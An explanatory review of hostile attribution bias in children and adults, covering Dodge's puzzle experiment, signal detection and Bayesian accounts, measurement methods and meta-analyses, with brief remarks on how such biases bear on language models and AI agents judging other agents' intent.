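# Human hostile attribution bias and hyperactive agency detection as precedents for AI

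## What it means to read intent wrongly

Hostile attribution bias is the tendency to read hostile intent into another person's harmful act when the intent is unclear. Psychologists have studied it since about 1980, mostly in children, because aggressive children show more of it than their classmates do. In a typical case, a boy bumps into a girl from behind in a school corridor, knocking her down, and keeps walking. She has perhaps a second to decide whether he meant it, and her decision affects whether she picks up her books or goes after him.

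She can go wrong in three quite different ways. Suppose there was no boy at all. The floor was wet, she slipped, and she is certain that somebody pushed her. That is a failure of agency detection, the judgement that a being with goals is present or caused what happened. (Some researchers think evolution left people with a mental mechanism that makes this mistake readily, the hyperactive agency detection device, or HADD.)

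If the boy is there again but has tripped over a bag, and she concludes that he rammed her on purpose, she has seen intent in an accident. Rosset (2008) proposed in *It's no accident* that people judge all actions intentional by default, and tested the idea on sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which can describe arson or a mishap with a candle. Psychologists call this proposed default the intentionality bias, but it is contested. Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues (2025) concluded from their own experiment in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited* that people do not automatically infer intention.

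The remaining mistake concerns motive. The boy may have bumped her deliberately but meant no harm, because he was playing tag or mistook her for his sister. Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, distinguish the ability to tell intentional acts from unintentional ones from the ability to infer the specific intention behind an act. Hostile attribution involves the second. Seeing malice in a push does presuppose that someone did it and did it on purpose, but that doesn't mean the same people make all three mistakes, or that one mechanism produces them.

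It can be odd to call a hostile reading an error. A good enough recording would settle whether a slip or a stumble was deliberate, but most research on hostile attribution uses ambiguous provocations, acts that harm or frustrate someone and leave open whether the other person meant it. The experimenter usually hasn't decided what the other person intended, so the child has no fact to get wrong. *'Was it meant to be mean?'* (van Dijk, Orobio de Castro and colleagues, 2018) says that children's attributions in such situations "cannot be called correct or incorrect". A single answer of "he did it on purpose" therefore doesn't reveal a bias. Only a pattern of answers can, and even a pattern has to be interpreted carefully.

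### Four reasons for a high rate of hostile judgements

Suppose one girl reads eight in ten bumps in the school corridor as hostile, and her friend reads two in ten as hostile. The first girl may be poor at telling a shove from a stumble, she may expect hostility before anything has happened, or she may need very little certainty before she treats a bump as an attack. It's also possible that the boys in the corridor really are hostile, and that her friend is the one misreading them.

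Signal detection theory, a framework from perception research, measures these possibilities separately. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) explains it with a scowling face, which sometimes belongs to an angry person and sometimes to one who is concentrating. Sensitivity, or discrimination, is how well the perceiver tells the angry faces from the others. Response bias, a neutral term here, is how readily the perceiver answers "angry" when the face is ambiguous. Accuracy alone doesn't separate the two. In one of the paper's simulations, a perceiver who leans towards seeing anger and another who leans equally far the other way both get about 80 percent of the faces right, although they would treat the people they meet very differently.

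Poor discrimination is the obvious explanation to consider in young children, who are still learning that other people have minds, and van Dijk and colleagues tested it. In their first study, 151 Dutch children aged three to seven heard four stories about themselves. In one, another child puts a block on the listener's tower and the tower collapses, and the story gives no reason for what he did. The experimenter asked whether he was being mean and, if so, whether he was a little mean or very mean. The children then took two standard tests of whether they understood that a person can believe something false. In one test, they saw that a pencil box held balloons and had to say what a teacher who had never looked inside would expect to find.

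Finally, the children heard four stories that did state the motive. The other child wanted either to help or to bully, and the tower either stood or fell, in all four combinations. A child who reads intent well should excuse the helper even when the tower falls, and should still think the bully is mean when it stands.

Children who understood false belief relied more on the stated motive, but that skill was almost unrelated to hostile answers to the ambiguous stories. The correlation was −0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance, and it was 0.08 in a second study with 85 children and staged puppet scenes. Children who gave more weight to the outcome also tended to give more hostile answers, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.30. So the children who gave more hostile answers could use a motive when they heard one, but an outcome such as a wrecked tower mattered more to them. The outcome finding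 came from exploratory analyses and the correlations are modest, but the two studies agree.

Waldman (1996), in *Aggressive Boys' Hostile Perceptual and Response Biases*, found that aggressive boys had hostile biases in detecting cues to intention, but no general deficit in detecting them. The biases remained after he controlled for inattention and impulsivity. The aggressive groups also proposed aggressive responses far more often than other boys did after acts they themselves had judged harmless, so hostile readings can't fully explain their aggression.

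The wording of an experimenter's question can also affect how often children attribute hostile intent. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, a study of a Brazilian birth cohort, reports that just over two-thirds of four-year-olds did so. Those children did not have higher aggression scores at six or seven. The researchers suspect that asking outright whether the character was mean prompted some of the "mean" answers, and they note that hostile readings may be normal at four.

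### The same knock with two different priors

What a person expects beforehand has a name in probability theory, the prior: how probable someone takes hostility to be before seeing the evidence at hand. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence to give a posterior, the probability after seeing it:

P(hostile | knock) = P(knock | hostile) × P(hostile) ÷ [P(knock | hostile) × P(hostile) + P(knock | accident) × P(accident)]

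To use invented numbers, suppose a hard knock from behind has probability 0.5 if the boy is hostile and 0.1 if it is an accident. The knock is then five times as likely under hostility, which is fairly strong evidence of it. The friend's prior probability of hostility is 0.1, so her posterior is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.09), or 0.36. The girl's prior is 0.3, so her posterior is 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.07), or 0.68. If each acts on the explanation she finds more likely, the girl retaliates and her friend does not.

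Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, because they felt the same knock and gave it the same weight. Which of them is better calibrated depends on how often boys in that corridor mean harm, and a psychologist can't tell that from their answers alone. If the true figure is 30 percent, the suspicious girl is right.

Researchers can estimate a person's prior by fitting such a model to a long series of their judgements. *What Are They Up To?* (2011) treats reading an intention from a filmed action as a trade-off between what the observer sees and what the observer already expected. *The computational relationship between reinforcement learning, social inference, and paranoia* (2022) applies the approach to suspicion, using a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. People higher in paranoia had stronger priors that their partner intended harm,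 but not that the partner was merely self-interested. *D2/D3 dopamine supports the precision of mental state inferences* (2024) defines the harm prior as the strength of the belief that the partner intends harm before the partner has done anything. Separating harm from self-interest is useful in the corridor example, where the boy may have barged through selfishly, because he was late and didn't care, or with hostility, because he wanted to knock her down.

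### What each mistake costs

A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. A false alarm treats an accident as an attack. A miss treats an attack as an accident. Let p be the probability that the act was hostile, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Treating the act as hostile has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and letting it go has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle for machine classifiers, which is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. For two options, that means treating the act as hostile when

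p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. Both girls are now above it, including the friend at 0.36. The threshold is higher when a false alarm is the worse error. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) works through a case where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 0.8, and neither girl should act at that level.

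One person can reasonably hold several thresholds at once, because the harm done by a mistaken belief depends on the action taken. If the boy was innocent, moving closer to the wall does almost no harm, but hitting him does a great deal. A girl whose posterior is 0.68 might sensibly move but not hit him, and an experimenter who recorded only one of these responses would get a skewed idea of what she believed.

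Discrimination, the ability to tell hostile acts from accidents, also affects the judgment. Suppose the threshold is still 0.1 and the prior 0.3, but the boy now stops and apologises. A knock with an apology has probability 0.05 if he was hostile and 0.5 if it was an accident. A girl who takes in the apology lowers her probability of hostility to 0.04 and lets it go. A girl who can't interpret apologies stays at 0.3 and treats the knock as an attack, even though both girls started with the same expectations and weigh the possible mistakes the same way.

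Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, use this logic to explain why evolution might favour lopsided judgement. Suppose a walker sees something long and thin in the grass, where sticks outnumber snakes nine to one, and ignoring a snake is fifty times as harmful as stepping away from a stick. By the formula above, the walker should step away whenever the chance of a snake is above about 2 percent, which is true even when the evidence is five times likelier to have come from a stick. Smoke detectors go off at burnt toast for the same reason. Haselton and Nettle also describe a case where the argument favours scepticism. A woman judging whether a man will stay and help raise a child could be harmed more by trusting a deserter than by passing up a reliable partner. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026) makes the same point about the theory in general, which predicts neither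 over-perception nor under-perception until someone establishes which error is more harmful. For corridor knocks, we can't work out from evolution which error that is.

A person can act as if someone is hostile without believing that he is. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, insist on separating the action from the belief. They imagine a bet that pays $10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses $1. Anyone sensible accepts the bet and almost always loses a dollar, without believing anything false. A lot of apparent paranoia could be like that, or it could come from distorted beliefs, and behaviour alone may not reveal which.

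When one kind of error is worse than another, the best strategy can be wrong more often. Lynn and Barrett simulated a setting in which a false alarm (seeing anger that isn't there) loses 15 points and a miss (overlooking real anger) loses only one. The most accurate strategy gets 84 percent of cases right and averages 7.1 points, while a more cautious one that is slower to see anger gets 82 percent right and averages 7.5.

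Real data rarely isolate one of these quantities. In *Does exposure to hostile environments predict enhanced emotion detection?*, Frankenhuis and Bijlstra (2018) compared how well 100 students and a community sample of 100 people with more exposure to hostile environments detected emotional faces in a crowd. They expected experience of danger to improve the detection of anger, but the community sample was less accurate and had a lower threshold, for sad faces as well as angry ones. It is hard to see why a lower threshold that was simply a sensible adjustment to danger would extend to sadness. *The effect of anxiety and its interplay with social cues* (2024) reports a cleaner separation. A fearful expression on an onlooker's face made participants readier to see aggression, while the threat of an electric shock changed neither their threshold nor their discrimination.

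### Comparing groups, and comparing people with machines

An ambiguous provocation has no right answer, so most of the human evidence comes from comparing groups who faced the same one. The usual measure is the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). A d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Van Dijk and colleagues' first study scored each answer 0 for not mean, 1 for a little mean and 2 for very mean. Boys averaged 1.31 and girls 1.10, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in each group, so d is roughly 0.35. At that size the two groups overlap heavily, and a child's sex is a poor predictor of how he or she will interpret a provocation.

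These human biases bear on artificial intelligence because language models learn from what people wrote and chose. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, most of it by people, including their quarrels and their guesses about each other's motives. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, often using people's judgements of which answers are better. Models could pick up human habits of suspicion at either stage, and post-training could also suppress them.

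The other reason is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, increasingly have to judge what other agents mean. An agent that finds a shared file missing is in a position much like the girl's. Another agent may have deleted the file as sabotage, by mistake, or because somebody told it to tidy up, or a disk may have failed with no agent involved. The cost rule applies directly if the probabilities are sound. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that when probabilities are overconfident, a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees the error rates it should, and that the traditional method gives no option to abstain from a verdict. Like the girl, the agent could ask what happened before accusing anyone.

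## The spoiled puzzle: Dodge's 1980 experiment and the model built on it

A popular theory in the 1970s was that aggressive children had trouble seeing things from someone else's position. As a graduate student, the American psychologist Kenneth Dodge tried teaching this skill to aggressive 12-year-old boys whom their classmates had rejected, using video cameras to show them what other children saw. The training had no effect on their behaviour. For his dissertation, he then asked more narrowly what aggressive boys do when another child harms them and they can't tell whether he meant to.

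He published the results as *Social cognition and children's aggressive behavior* (1980) and described them again in *Children's Defensive Mindset* (2024). The boys were 7 to 12 years old. Half were chronically aggressive, according to teachers' ratings and classmates' nominations, and the other half were well adjusted.

### A crash over the intercom

Each boy came to the laboratory alone and worked on a puzzle for a prize, while a boy he had never met supposedly did the same next door. During a break halfway through, he heard over an intercom what seemed to be the other boy entering the room where he had left his puzzle and remarking on how much of it was done. The voice was a recording, and Dodge randomly assigned each boy to hear one of three versions.

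In the hostile version, the rival said in an unfriendly voice that he didn't want the boy to win and would mess up the puzzle, and then there was a crash. In the benign version, he sounded friendly and decided to help by adding some pieces, and after the crash he said he hadn't meant to drop it. In the ambiguous version, he said nothing after his opening remark, and there was a pause before the crash.

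Every boy had lost the same puzzle and, with it, the prize. The experimenter then took him to another room, showed him the rival's half-finished puzzle and left him alone with it while a hidden camera ran. These were the rates of retaliation:

| Recording | Aggressive boys | Non-aggressive boys |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 47% | 40% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 7% |
| Benign | 0% | 0% |

Aggressive boys retaliated about three times as often as the other boys after the ambiguous recording, the only one that made each boy supply the rival's motive himself. When the rival had clearly wronged them, they behaved much like the other boys, and when he had clearly made a mistake, they left his puzzle alone. Worse tempers alone don't explain this pattern, because they should have led to more damage after all three recordings.

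Bayes' rule offers one explanation. When a rival announces that he will wreck the puzzle, or apologises, the evidence is so strong that the boy's prior expectation hardly matters. A pause and a crash are weak evidence, so his prior matters much more. The aggressive boys may have had a higher prior for sabotage or needed less suspicion to act, and the hidden camera couldn't distinguish between the two.

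Dodge concludes that the aggressive boys responded to the ambiguous crash as if it had been hostile. That is too strong, because only 20 percent of them retaliated after the ambiguous crash, compared with 47 percent after the hostile one. The groups also seem to have been small, since the nonzero percentages match 7, 6, 3 and 1 boys out of 15. If the groups were that size, the key result is that three aggressive boys retaliated after the ambiguous crash and one nonaggressive boy did. Chance alone would give the aggressive boys a lead at least that big about 30 percent of the time. The finding is credible mainly because many later studies, using other methods, also linked hostile interpretations to aggression.

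The hidden camera recorded only behavior, so Dodge also asked boys about their beliefs. He had them imagine a classmate touching them on the shoulder from behind, or spilling milk on their lap, for no stated reason. Each boy explained why the classmate had probably done it and said what he himself would do next. When boys thought the act was hostile, they said they would retaliate 60 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when they thought it was an accident. Aggressive boys gave a hostile explanation 25 percent of the time and the others 17 percent. This gap appeared whether or not the classmate in the story had a reputation for aggression, and it was wider among older boys.

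A hostile explanation raised the rate of retaliation by 34 percentage points, and aggressive boys gave such explanations 8 points more often. If both groups acted on their beliefs in the same way, the difference in their beliefs would lead aggressive boys to retaliate in about three more stories out of every hundred (0.34 × 0.08 ≈ 0.03). This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that reading intent is only a small part of what makes some boys so much more aggressive than others.

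### Six steps from the crash to the response

Dodge proposed a general account of those other parts in 1986. He and the psychologist Nicki Crick revised it in *A review and reformulation of social information-processing mechanisms in children's social adjustment* (1994). Their social information processing model describes six mental steps between a social event and a child's response, and a problem at any of them can lead to aggression.

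A boy who has just heard the ambiguous crash starts by encoding cues, which means taking in what happened: the remark, the tone of voice, the pause and the noise. He can't attend to everything, and a boy on the alert for trouble may fix on the crash and miss the tone. Dodge describes an experiment by Gouze in which boys of four and five watched puppets fight or share while waiting to press a button when a red light came on. The more a boy's reactions slowed during the fights, the more often he attacked other children on the playground. But encoding a cue takes more than looking at it. In *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model*, Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro (2021) describe an eye-tracking study in which aggressive children looked at non-hostile cues more than their classmates did, yet remembered less of them.

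The boy then interprets the cues, deciding whether the rival dropped the puzzle or threw it. He can go wrong at this step through hostile attribution bias or through simple inaccuracy. In a 1986 study that Dodge describes, aggressive children watched filmed provocations and were worse than other children at recognising helpful intent, but better at recognising hostile intent. Dodge treats the second result as a real skill, but it could equally be a response bias, since a readiness to answer "hostile" would produce both results.

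Memory affects both of these steps. If older children have often broken this boy's things, he listens for sabotage and so is more likely to notice whatever fits it. He also judges this crash by the earlier incidents. His memories therefore change both his prior and the evidence he takes in. Afterwards he adds this episode to those memories. Dodge stresses that people remember their interpretation of an event rather than a faithful recording of it, so the boy may remember a rival who wrecked his puzzle, although he never found out whether that was true.

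Next he clarifies his goals. He might want to win, to get even, to stay out of trouble or to get on with the other boy. In a study by Rose and Asher, children who habitually chose revenge, even against their friends, had the most trouble with other children. Dodge now gives emotion a larger role at this step than the 1994 model did. In an experiment from his laboratory, children's heart rates rose sharply when they watched a film of a child being bumped in the back. The increase was larger in aggressive children, especially boys, and took longer to subside.

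Once he has a goal, the boy recalls or constructs possible responses. He could break the rival's puzzle, ask him what happened, tell the experimenter or do nothing. Aggressive children tend to think of fewer peaceful options, although this partly depends on how much time they have. Verhoef and colleagues cite an experiment in which aggressive, rejected children suggested more ways to escalate a conflict than other children when they had to answer immediately, but not when they had to wait 20 seconds.

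Some young people have trouble at this step even when they know the act was an accident. In *Accidental and Ambiguous Situations Reveal Specific Social Information Processing Biases and Deficits*, 220 adolescents watched filmed problems on a mobile app. When the act was clearly an accident, those with clinical levels of behaviour problems produced and chose more aggressive responses than the others did. Dodge's boys, by contrast, didn't retaliate at all after the benign recording.

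Fontaine and Dodge proposed in 2006 that a child weighs a possible response by multiplying how likely he thinks each outcome is by how much he values it, then adding up the products. Nobody supposes that children do this arithmetic consciously. To use invented numbers, suppose the boy is 90 percent sure that breaking the rival's puzzle will feel satisfying, which he values at 4, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the experimenter will catch him, which he values at −10. The total is 3.6 − 2, or 1.6. If he put the chance of getting caught at 50 percent, the total would be −1.4. Leaving him alone in the room presumably made the lower estimate more natural.

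In this account, the boy acts on a response as soon as its total passes some minimum, so a better idea may never occur to him. Anger or tiredness can lower the minimum, and a watching teacher can raise it. Weighing responses this way also helps explain why children who see hostile intent don't always fight. Dodge and his colleagues found that depressed children often saw hostile intent too, but thought retaliation was a bad idea and preferred to withdraw.

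The remaining step is enactment. A boy may sensibly decide to ask the rival what happened, but then ask in a tone that starts a fight. In role plays from the 1986 research, interviewers told children which response to act out, such as asking another child to return a toy. Aggressive children still performed it less competently.

### Do children really take all six steps?

Dodge begins his 2024 account with a 12-year-old psychiatric patient he calls Rocky. Dodge, who was Rocky's therapist, came up behind him and tapped him on the shoulder. Rocky spun round and punched Dodge in the stomach, then recognised him and apologised. It is hard to see how Rocky could have set a goal, listed his options and weighed their outcomes in that moment.

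Verhoef and colleagues argue that children often skip most of the steps. In what they call the automatic mode, a child encodes a cue, has an immediate emotional reaction and does whatever he has learned to do when he feels that way, without judging intent. They expect this when arousal is very low or very high, and expect reflection when it is moderate. If they are right, some children who explain a punch by saying "he did it on purpose" may have thrown it without judging intent first. The boys in the puzzle experiment had to walk to another room before they could retaliate, so they had more time to think than a child shoved in a corridor.

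It is also uncertain how separate the steps are. In the 1986 research, measures taken at four different steps each improved predictions of how aggressively a child would behave. But children who show a bias at one step tend to show it at others, and in 2022 Dodge and his colleagues found that a single underlying tendency, which he calls a defensive mindset, could account for much of the overlap. Dodge used to think each bias developed independently, but now thinks the mindset produces them. The correlations are compatible with that idea, but they can't establish which causes which.

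### Hitting back and hitting for gain

A boy might break his rival's puzzle because he is angry and thinks the rival broke his. This is reactive aggression, which is retaliation or defence against a perceived threat or provocation. He might also break it to win the prize. This is proactive aggression, which is planned and aims at some gain. The boys in Dodge's benign condition had lost their puzzles too and had the same chance to ruin the rival's, but none of them did, so it is unlikely that the retaliation in the other conditions was mainly about the prize.

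The model predicts that hostile attribution should be associated with reactive aggression, and proactive aggression with expecting aggression to bring rewards. Dodge and John Coie tested the first prediction in 1987. They used teachers' ratings to sort boys into groups and showed them films in which one boy provoked another with unclear intent. The reactively aggressive boys, including those who were also proactively aggressive, saw hostile intent about twice as often as the rest. Boys who were only proactively aggressive did not show the bias.

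Dodge and Coie also watched boys play together for 45 minutes on each of five days, and recorded 551 acts of reactive aggression and 1,866 of proactive aggression. A boy's tendency to see hostile intent had a correlation of 0.20 with his rate of reactive aggression and 0.05 with his rate of proactive aggression, and only the first was statistically significant. That fits the prediction, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in reactive aggression between boys, and one correlation can be significant and another not without the two differing reliably from each other.

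Crick and Dodge reported a similar division in 1996, linking reactive aggression to hostile attribution and proactive aggression to favourable expectations of aggression. *Reactive and Proactive Aggression in School Children*, a 1997 paper whose first study included 585 boys and girls, also found that only the proactively aggressive groups expected good results from aggression.

Bushman and Anderson (2001) argued that psychologists should drop the division. One act can serve both purposes, as when a boy breaks a puzzle to get even and to win. Angry aggression can also be planned, as when a boy spends a week plotting revenge, and aggression for gain can be impulsive, as when a boy grabs a toy out of habit.

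It can also be hard in practice to measure reactive and proactive aggression separately. One reactive item in Dodge and Coie's questionnaire is about striking back when teased, and one proactive item is about using physical force to dominate. A teacher who knows that a boy hits people a lot might agree with both, whatever his reasons. The correlation between the two kinds of aggression has ranged from −0.10 to 0.87 across studies, and at the upper end the questionnaires barely distinguish them.

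A large review did not support the prediction. In *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited*, Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues (2019) combined 111 studies and expected hostile attribution to be linked more strongly to reactive aggression than to aggression in general. The effect sizes were d = 0.36 for reactive aggression and d = 0.33 for aggression in general, and they did not differ reliably (p = 0.60).

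Their main explanation is that most aggressive children are reactive at least some of the time, so samples chosen for general aggression already include a lot of reactive aggression. They also point out that only one of the 26 effect sizes for reactive aggression came from children in clinical treatment, who tend to show a stronger link. Both explanations are reasonable. The comparison also wasn't a direct test of the theory, because Verhoef and colleagues left out the results for proactive aggression wherever a study reported the two types separately. Still, if aggressive children who aren't reactive are so hard to find, the distinction between reactive and proactive aggression probably works better for classifying acts than children.

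### Watching for threat and reading it in

Researchers usually study encoding and interpretation separately, although the model links them. In *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, Puzzo, Hamid-Saifullah and colleagues (2026) measured both in 67 adults from the general population. For interpretation, participants rated how well a hostile word such as "inconsiderate" fitted an ambiguous sentence. For attention, they looked for two faces in a rapid stream of scrambled pictures. People often miss the second face if it appears too soon after the first. The researchers compared how well each person detected an angry face after a neutral one and a neutral face after an angry one.

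Fifty-three of the participants also played a reaction-time game, designed to measure aggression, against an opponent who didn't exist. Before each round, they set the volume and length of the unpleasant noise the opponent would hear if he lost. The opponent's settings grew harsher over the course of the game to provoke the participants.

People with a stronger hostile interpretation bias described themselves as more aggressive (a correlation of 0.36), but they didn't reliably choose harsher noise. People who paid more attention to angry faces tended to choose harsher noise (a correlation of 0.29), but this result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Attention to angry faces was not reliably linked to how aggressive people said they were.

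The two biases mattered most together. Under high provocation, attention to angry faces predicted harsher noise among people who also scored high on hostile interpretation, but not among those who scored low. This result did hold after the correction. It is what one would expect from Crick and Dodge's model, since someone who both notices threat and reads hostility into unclear events has two reasons to hit back.

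However, it would be unwise to rely on this result heavily. Puzzo and colleagues found no significant combined effect under low provocation, but they report no test of whether the effect differed between the two levels of provocation, and the provocation itself made participants only slightly harsher. The attention measure is a bigger problem. They give no estimate of its reliability, and participants on average missed the second face more often when it was angry than when it was neutral. If angry faces grab attention, participants should have missed them less often, so it isn't clear what a high score means.

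## How strong the link with aggression is, and how it is measured

Most of what psychologists know about hostile attribution comes from children's answers to short stories. *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment* (Iselin, DeCoster and colleagues, 2025) used ten such stories with 566 children in Colombia, Italy and the United States. In one, children imagine that another child bumps them into a puddle while they are wearing new shoes. They score 0 if they say it was an accident and 1 if they say the other child did it on purpose. Each child's hostile attribution score is the average over all ten stories. The children averaged 0.43 when they were about 11 and 0.39 nearly three years later.

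A child who lost track of the stories and guessed every time would score about 0.5, which would make him look slightly more hostile than the typical child even though his answers reflected no opinion about anyone's motives. Because the link between these scores and aggression is small, measurement flaws like this one could matter.

### Ways of asking why it happened

Some versions add pictures. *High quality implementation of 4Rs + MTP increases classroom emotional support*, a study of a school programme, describes one with six scenes and four possible explanations for each. If a ball hits the child, for instance, choosing the explanation that it slipped scores 0, and choosing the explanation that the other student was being mean scores 1. Alsem, Keulen and colleagues (2022), in *Capturing mechanisms of change*, played children recorded stories and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how much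 the other child intended to be mean, and how much he did it to bother them.

In a video version, the child watches a provocation, such as one child bumping another in the back, and has to remember that the victim represents him. Verhoef and colleagues give this as an example of how these tasks can strain a child's memory.

A staged encounter requires less imagination from the child, because something really happens to them. Dodge's spoiled puzzle came close to this, but the rival was only a recording. When the rival is a real child, the researcher can ask the same question about motive moments after the event.

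The form of the question can change the answers. *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* raised the concern that asking children outright whether a character was mean prompts them to say yes. An open question ("Why did he do that?") avoids this, but some children who think it was an accident struggle with words like "unintended" and may sound more suspicious than they are. However, an earlier meta-analysis, from 2002, found that the gap between aggressive and other children was about the same whether they answered openly, on a rating scale or by multiple choice. The format may affect the overall number of hostile answers more than the difference between groups.

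Children may also say what they think an adult wants to hear. Verhoef and colleagues suspect that paper-and-pencil stories encourage this by reminding children of an exam, but they had no data to test the idea. *Virtual Triggers Real Reactions* (Westerveld, Asscher and Creemers, 2025) reports relevant data from 84 young men and boys in two Dutch juvenile detention centres. Those who agreed more with flattering statements about themselves, such as "I never offend other people", agreed less with statements of distrust, such as "no one can be trusted" (correlation −0.24). Agreement with the flattering statements had no reliable link with how hostile they judged characters to be in a virtual-reality task. If aggressive people hide their suspicions more than others do, questionnaires will understate the link between suspicion and aggression.

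### A questionnaire for adults

Researchers who study adults often use the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire. It describes 15 unpleasant events: five deliberate, five accidental and five ambiguous. In one, the respondent walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh. Respondents rate how intentional the act was, how angry they would feel and how much they would blame the people involved. They also write why they think those people did it and what they would do about it. Trained raters score the explanation for hostility and the planned response for aggression.

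Scoring the written answers takes a lot of work, so Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025) tried using language models in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*. They had answers from 170 adults, half of whom had a traumatic brain injury. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Flan-T5-Large on the answers from half of the participants, training the models further to predict the scores that human raters had given. They then compared the models' scores for the remaining 86 people with the average of two human raters' scores.

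GPT-3.5-Turbo's hostility scores correlated at 0.93 with the average of the two human raters' scores, while the two raters' scores correlated at just under 0.88 with each other. An average of two raters contains less noise than either rater alone, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model is better than a person. A third human as consistent as the first two should reach about 0.91 against the same average, so the model did roughly as well as a trained rater. It also reproduced the difference between the groups on the ambiguous events. Its hostility scores averaged 1.98 for the adults with brain injuries and 1.68 for the others, compared with 1.97 and 1.69 from the human raters.

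The model did less well with answers from 144 undergraduates in a separate study. On the ambiguous events, its correlation with the human scores fell to 0.75 for hostility and 0.54 for aggression. Lyu and colleagues attribute the low figure for aggression to answers that were harder to interpret, since the human raters also agreed less about them. But the raters' agreement was still 0.78, so that can't be the whole explanation. Ambiguous events matter most for measuring the bias, so anyone using the model on a new population would be wise to have people check a sample of its scores. Both models were old by 2025, and a newer one might do better, but any model that learns from human raters will also pick up any habits those raters share.

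### Two meta-analyses and a small effect

*Hostile attribution of intent and aggressive behavior* (Orobio de Castro, Veerman and colleagues, 2002) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one estimate. It covers research on children up to January 1998, and Verhoef and colleagues extended it to October 2017.

| | Orobio de Castro and colleagues (2002) | Verhoef and colleagues (2019) |
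|---|---|---|
| Studies | 41 | 111 |
| Effect sizes | one per study | 219 |
| Participants | 6,017 | 29,272 |
| Average effect | d = 0.35 | d = 0.33 |

The two averages are almost the same, but they aren't independent, because the later analysis includes nearly all the earlier studies, which supply 51 of its 219 effect sizes. The other 168 are new, so the estimate has held up well as the evidence has grown. The later average has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.39, and 186 of the 219 effects are in the expected direction.

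If the hostile attribution scores of aggressive and non-aggressive children form two bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.33 means that the curves overlap by about 87 percent. About 63 percent of the aggressive children score above the average non-aggressive child, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. If one child is picked at random from each group, the aggressive child has the higher score about 59 percent of the time. The equivalent correlation is about 0.16, which means that differences in hostile attribution account for less than 3 percent of the variation in aggression.

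An average like this can be too high if studies that find nothing are never published. Verhoef and colleagues asked other researchers for unpublished results, and the 16 effect sizes from those studies averaged 0.54, compared with 0.31 for the published data. However, their plot of the results shows more small studies with large positive effects than with large negative ones. They suggest that this is because studies of children in clinical treatment tend to be small and to find larger effects. That is plausible, but the plot can't rule out some missing results.

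The strength of the link also seems to vary between studies by more than chance would explain. About 69 percent of the variation in effect sizes came from differences between studies, and only 24 percent from sampling error, the chance variation from testing a limited number of children.

### Why some studies find a much stronger link

The most striking difference is between the ways of presenting the provocation. These are the averages from the 2019 meta-analysis, which leave out 25 effect sizes from studies where the method was unclear:

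| How the child met the provocation | Effect sizes | Children | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story the child read | 30 | 6,363 | 0.44 |
| Story someone read aloud or played | 82 | 10,152 | 0.36 |
| Pictures | 7 | 1,340 | 0.25 |
| Pictures with sound | 32 | 2,756 | 0.27 |
| Video | 35 | 3,674 | 0.23 |
| Doll play | 3 | 98 | 0.27 |
| Computer game against a supposed peer | 2 | 75 | 0.36 |
| Encounter with a real peer | 3 | 57 | 1.33 |

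If d were 1.33 instead of 0.33, the two bell curves would overlap by only about half, and the teacher would win her bet 83 percent of the time. Verhoef and colleagues think that real encounters make children angry, and that anger leads them to see hostile intent that a calm child listening to a story wouldn't see. If they are right, about 98 percent of the evidence comes from methods that miss most of the effect.

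But the 1.33 comes from two studies with 57 children in total. Treating those children as a single sample gives a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.9, which is too narrow because it ignores differences between the studies. Both studies also selected children with extreme aggression scores, which tends to make a difference look bigger. The rest of the table doesn't fit the explanation very well either, because stories that children read for themselves produced a reliably larger effect than videos did, even though a film should be more gripping than a printed paragraph.

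In *Interactive Virtual Reality versus Vignette-Based Assessment of Children's Aggressive Social Information Processing*, Verhoef, Verhulp and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more directly with 184 Dutch boys aged 7 to 13, deliberately including many from special schools for disruptive behaviour. Each boy put on a headset and entered a virtual classroom, where he could build a tower of blocks or knock down cans with balls. The researchers told him that the other children were real, although an experimenter controlled them. In one scene, two of them refused to let him join their game, and in another, a boy ruined his game. About a week earlier or later, each boy heard the same events as recorded stories.

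The boys rated their emotional engagement at 5.6 out of 10 in virtual reality and 2.9 for the stories. When the virtual boy ruined their game, their ratings of his hostile intent had a correlation of 0.29 with their teachers' ratings of their aggression, compared with 0.07 for the matching story. This is good evidence that a calm story can miss a link with aggression. But when other children left them out of a game, the correlation was close to zero in both virtual reality and the stories. The correlation of 0.29 is also equivalent to a d of about 0.6, less than half the figure for real encounters, and the sample was chosen to include many aggressive boys.

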